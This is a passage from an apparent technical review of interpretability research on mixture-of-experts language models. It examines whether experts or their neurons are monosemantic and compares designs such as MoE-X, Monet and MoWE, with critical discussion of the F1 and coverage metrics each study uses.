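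This is only indirect evidence about neurons in language models. As in the original toy model, the compressed numbers are not neurons, and Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features don't overlap, whether or not each has its own neuron. All three networks selected between a fifth and a quarter of their experts, so comparing them shows the effect of having more experts, not of selecting a smaller fraction, although Herbst and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that sparser routing reduces superposition.

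The measure is also ambiguous. Dividing by k makes sense if p_e is the probability that the router selects an expert, because those probabilities add up to k. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe p_e as the average routing weight, and those weights add up to 1. In that case, the formula would halve the result for the network that selects two experts and divide it by five for the one that selects five, regardless of what the networks had learned.

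#### No sharp phase change

In dense toy networks, a small change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly change whether it is left out, gets its own dimension, or shares one with other features. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for such phase changes in networks with two or three features and one or two dimensions per expert. They trained ten networks for each combination of rarity and importance and kept the one with the lowest loss. The dense networks had clear boundaries between the three outcomes. In networks with two or three experts, the changes were mostly gradual, and features overlapped less.

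Part of the reason is probably that the networks with experts had more dimensions in total, since each expert in this experiment was as large as the whole dense network. For instance, with two features and two one-dimensional experts, each feature can have its own dimension, while the dense network has only one dimension for both.

### Can a whole expert have one role?

If an expert's neurons are fairly interpretable and the router sends it only related tokens, the expert might have a single function that we can describe. This would make large models much easier to study, because a layer has far fewer experts than neurons. Herbst and colleagues tested the idea on every expert in 8 layers of OLMoE, 3 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 3 layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which selects 6 experts per token.

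They found the passages on which an expert had the greatest effect, measured as the length of its output vector multiplied by its routing weight. They gave a language model 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it describe the expert in one sentence. They then checked the description with a detection test on 20 other passages. Ten of these activated the expert and came from the same set of strongest passages.

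Most experts had an F1 score above 0.8, and Qwen3's often scored above 0.9. Some had surprisingly specific descriptions:

- An expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and its description scored a perfect 1.0.
- Another OLMoE expert predicts terms from role-playing games, with a score of 0.82. The router mostly sends it common words such as "and" and "into", but in passages about games, where it makes words like "raid" and "dungeon" more likely.
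- A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

The descriptions that failed were often too narrow. One expert's description was "achievement and overcoming verbs", because its strongest examples included "defeat" and "prevail". The expert also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the description fitted only a tenth of the test passages that activated it and scored 0.18.

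#### Testing the descriptions on new sentences

To test whether experts affect the output as described, Herbst and colleagues used a language model to help write prompts based on the descriptions. Each prompt has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 prompts each and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much their outputs raised the target's score.

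In most cases, the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. Both results are weak evidence. OLMoE selects only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score is in the top eight. A router that used all experts equally would leave out any given one 87.5% of the time, so 80% on unrelated prompts is no better than chance. More usefully, the router selected the experts much more often on prompts that matched their descriptions. Herbst and colleagues did not switch any experts off, however, so the test does not show that the model needed them to predict the target.

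#### Narrow tasks or broad subjects?

Earlier studies disagreed about what experts specialize in. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers reported that different subjects, such as code and biology, use different experts. The Mixtral paper found no obvious pattern by topic. Both it and the OpenMoE paper suggested that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts instead perform narrow tasks. An expert that works only on LaTeX, for instance, may close brackets rather than handle LaTeX in general.

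To support this, they grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. The score is 0 if there is no difference and 1 if there is no overlap. The LaTeX expert's score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000, and many other experts in late layers followed the same pattern. They take this as evidence that these experts perform narrow tasks, because an expert devoted to a broad subject should already stand out with 10 clusters.

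The pattern is good evidence that experts don't specialize in broad subjects, but it can't show that each expert has only one task. Splitting clusters can reveal differences that the larger clusters averaged away but can't hide any, so the score almost always rises. An expert that promotes LaTeX brackets, cooking terms and Korean surnames would also score low with 10 clusters and high with 5,000.

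### Evidence that experts mix unrelated topics

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that experts are like polysemantic neurons, in that each handles several unrelated narrow topics. Experts have to handle more than one topic because there are many more topics than experts. Unrelated topics may be easier to combine because they seldom occur together, as with features that share neurons. Load balancing over only a few sequences can also lead experts to handle unrelated topics, because it stops them from specializing in a subject, as Qiu and colleagues found.

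To test this, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They then grouped short descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One expert responded to both preprocessor commands in C code and herbs and spices.

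Experts therefore seem somewhat more coherent than random collections, but far from having a single subject. However, grouping features by meaning could miss a shared task. If an expert closed brackets in mathematics, code and ordinary prose, its features would fall into three clusters. Lasy and colleagues accept that experts may group inputs by the processing they need rather than by their content, and leave the question open.

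#### Why the same method gets such different scores

Lasy and colleagues also applied Herbst and colleagues' labelling method in a stricter test. The average F1 score was only 0.305 for OLMoE and 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

Part of the difference comes from the ratio of positive to negative examples. The original test had 10 positive and 10 negative examples, so answering yes every time would score 0.67. The new one had 15 positive and 85 negative examples, a ratio closer to how often the router selects an expert, and answering yes every time would score 0.26. A description that fits 80% of positive examples and wrongly fits 20% of negative ones would score 0.80 in the original test and 0.55 in the new one.

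The rest of the drop to 0.305 needs another explanation. The original test took its positive examples from the passages where the expert had the greatest effect, while the new one included ordinary passages. The new scorer also rejected examples that merely contained the right kind of word. The high scores probably show that experts, like some neurons, are easy to describe when their effect is strongest. They don't show that one sentence covers most of what an expert does.

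Lasy and colleagues raised the scores to 0.602 for OLMoE and 0.492 for gpt-oss-20b by describing each expert using the 45 features most relevant to its selection. But these descriptions can list many unrelated topics, so they can predict routing better without the experts being monosemantic. Lasy and colleagues did not repeat the tests of single neurons, each of which could cover only one topic even if the expert as a whole covers many.

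#### Overlap between experts

Other research finds that very different texts use many of the same experts. In its review of recent work, *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes experts as often polysemantic and routing as only weakly related to subjects people would recognize. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that several studies have found a small group of experts that does most of the processing on every subject, while other experts are more sensitive to the subject.

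Wang and colleagues trace these patterns to the router's simplicity. If P is the matrix that turns a token's vector h into expert scores, then for any two tokens

$$\lVert Ph_1-Ph_2\rVert\le\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

where ‖P‖ is the most that the router can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores. The reverse isn't true, because the router reduces thousands of numbers to one score per expert and discards most of the differences between tokens. Two unrelated tokens can get the same scores, which helps explain how an expert might receive both C code and spices.

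In one set of experiments, when different models answered the same mathematics question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In deep layers, a model sometimes used nearly identical experts to process unrelated prompts, though different experts became important once it began generating text. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b selected largely the same experts for the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, but the selections differed more in later layers. This difference contradicts the view that experts respond only to particular tokens.

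Heavy overlap between the experts used for different answers is evidence against experts specializing in subjects, but weaker evidence against them performing narrow tasks. Nearly every long answer needs commas, closing brackets and common verbs, so two answers could use the same experts even if each expert did only one thing. Comparing individual tokens that need the same operation would be a better test than comparing whole answers.

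### Designing experts to be interpretable

The models discussed so far were built for performance, but Yang and colleagues designed a mixture-of-experts model, MoE-X, to have interpretable neurons. They first tested which properties of an ordinary MLP layer affect interpretability, using small language models trained on written records of chess games. Chess is useful because researchers can compare a neuron's activations with facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a particular square.

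Their main measure, coverage, is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each fact, averaged over all the facts. Widening the MLP layers raised coverage more efficiently than enlarging the whole model. With token vectors of width 512, a model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons and a sparse autoencoder of 4,096 units scored 0.45, with a similar number of total parameters. Some of the wider model's advantage may come from having twice as many units to choose from.

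Making the activations sparser, with ReLU or a top-k rule, usually raised coverage too, especially in larger models. But the sparsest setting was not always the best, and Yang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which setting would be. They also tried an L1 penalty, but it was hard to tune and barely reduced the number of active neurons. Cetin and colleagues later made an L1 penalty work very well in larger models, so the earlier failure may have been due to the set-up.

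#### Sparse experts and a router that favours them

MoE-X makes two changes to a standard mixture of experts. It uses ReLU inside the experts, and its router selects the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Counting active neurons directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights. If the inputs to an expert's D neurons are roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ for the current token, then

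$$\text{expected number of active neurons}=D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With 2,048 neurons and a standard deviation of 1, an expert with a mean of −1 should have about 325 active neurons, and one with a mean of −2 about 47, so the router would prefer the latter. The estimates closely followed the true counts. Training can also raise an expert's chance of selection by making its activations sparser, so the router adds some pressure towards sparsity.

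The table compares chess models that use the same number of parameters per move. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the neurons. The standard mixture of experts and MoE-X both select 2 of 8 experts.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
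| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard, with ReLU experts | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| Standard, with the new router | – | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard mixture of experts already achieved most of the gain in coverage, which supports Herbst and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also avoided one of the problems in Herbst and colleagues' test by multiplying each neuron's value by its routing weight, so neurons in unselected experts counted as zero. But the mixture-of-experts models had four times as many neurons to choose from as the dense models, which would raise coverage even if routing had no effect.

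Making the neurons' activations sparser had mixed effects. In the experts, ReLU cut the average number of non-zero neurons from about 4,091 to 166, improved reconstruction considerably and lowered coverage slightly. In the dense model, ReLU lowered both scores, contrary to the general trend in the earlier experiments. The new router added very little. These results fit the idea that width matters more than sparsity for finding a fact in one neuron, though sparsity seems to help when the layer is wide enough.

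#### Results on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text and tested written descriptions of 1,000 random neurons. They drew examples evenly from ten levels of activation, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small. The medium MoE-X did better, but it had an advantage because it was still compared with an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small.

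On one collection of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for a standard mixture of experts. But it used 180 million parameters per token, and GPT-2 Small uses 124 million, so the improvement over GPT-2 doesn't show that neurons can be made clearer without making predictions worse. The small MoE-X predicted this text slightly less well than the standard mixture of experts, and the medium one predicted it slightly better.

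#### Monet and its many tiny experts

Park and colleagues introduced Monet, which has far more experts, about as many as a language model has tokens in its vocabulary. With enough experts, each might need to represent only one thing. According to Lasy and colleagues, Park and colleagues showed that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows.

On the chess test, two versions of Monet had coverage scores of 0.312 and 0.283, below the dense GELU model's 0.356, and their reconstruction scores were lower too. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet scored lower because it builds its experts by combining parts from two shared sets, so the experts can't vary independently. The test was small and came from the designers of a competing model, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that adding experts is not enough on its own to make a model more interpretable.

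#### Giving each expert its own place to write

In a standard mixture-of-experts layer, every selected expert adds a full-width vector to the output, so experts with different roles can affect the same coordinates. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a design, MoWE, in which each expert receives the whole token vector but contributes to only its own part of the output. The paper's language model has 768 experts per layer, each with eight neurons and one output coordinate, and selects 38 for each token.

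They scored output coordinates rather than neurons. A language model described a coordinate from its 20 strongest passages and then rated how well the description fitted the next 20. To penalize vague descriptions, they compared this rating, r, with the rating q of a description written for another coordinate:

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

For the standard mixture of experts, r was 0.630 and q was 0.495, so most of the apparent fit came from descriptions that suited many coordinates. The table also gives the specificity of a random rotation, which mixes the coordinates without losing information.

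| Model | Held-out loss | Specificity | After random rotation | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 | – |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |

Mankash and colleagues found that output coordinates in the dense and standard mixture-of-experts models were no clearer than random directions, while those in MoWE were about as clear as the units of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. This does not contradict the results for neurons in standard experts, because they did not score the neurons, and Arora and colleagues found in dense models that features are much more likely to line up with neurons than with output coordinates.

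They credit the separate outputs for the improvement, but sparsity may also contribute. A MoWE coordinate receives nothing from its expert on about 95% of tokens, while coordinates in the other models are almost always non-zero. A small experiment with 32 known hidden causes somewhat supports their explanation. Routing carried about as much information about the causes in a standard mixture of experts as in MoWE, but individual output coordinates were more closely tied to single causes in MoWE. However, MoWE's coordinates were also sparser in this experiment, so it does not separate the two explanations either.

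MoWE's coordinates also gave more control over the model than the dense model's did. Mankash and colleagues stored the values of seven coordinates from one example of a refusal and added them while the model read each of 100 dangerous requests. In every case, the most likely next word became one that could begin a refusal. The same method had no effect on the dense model. They did not test whether the model would go on to refuse.

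The separate outputs made the model considerably worse at predicting text than a standard mixture of experts. At roughly equal computation, replacing the dense layers with MoWE lowered the loss by only 0.035, compared with 0.232 for the standard mixture. MoWE's perplexity was therefore about 22% higher, although the standard model had a third more parameters.
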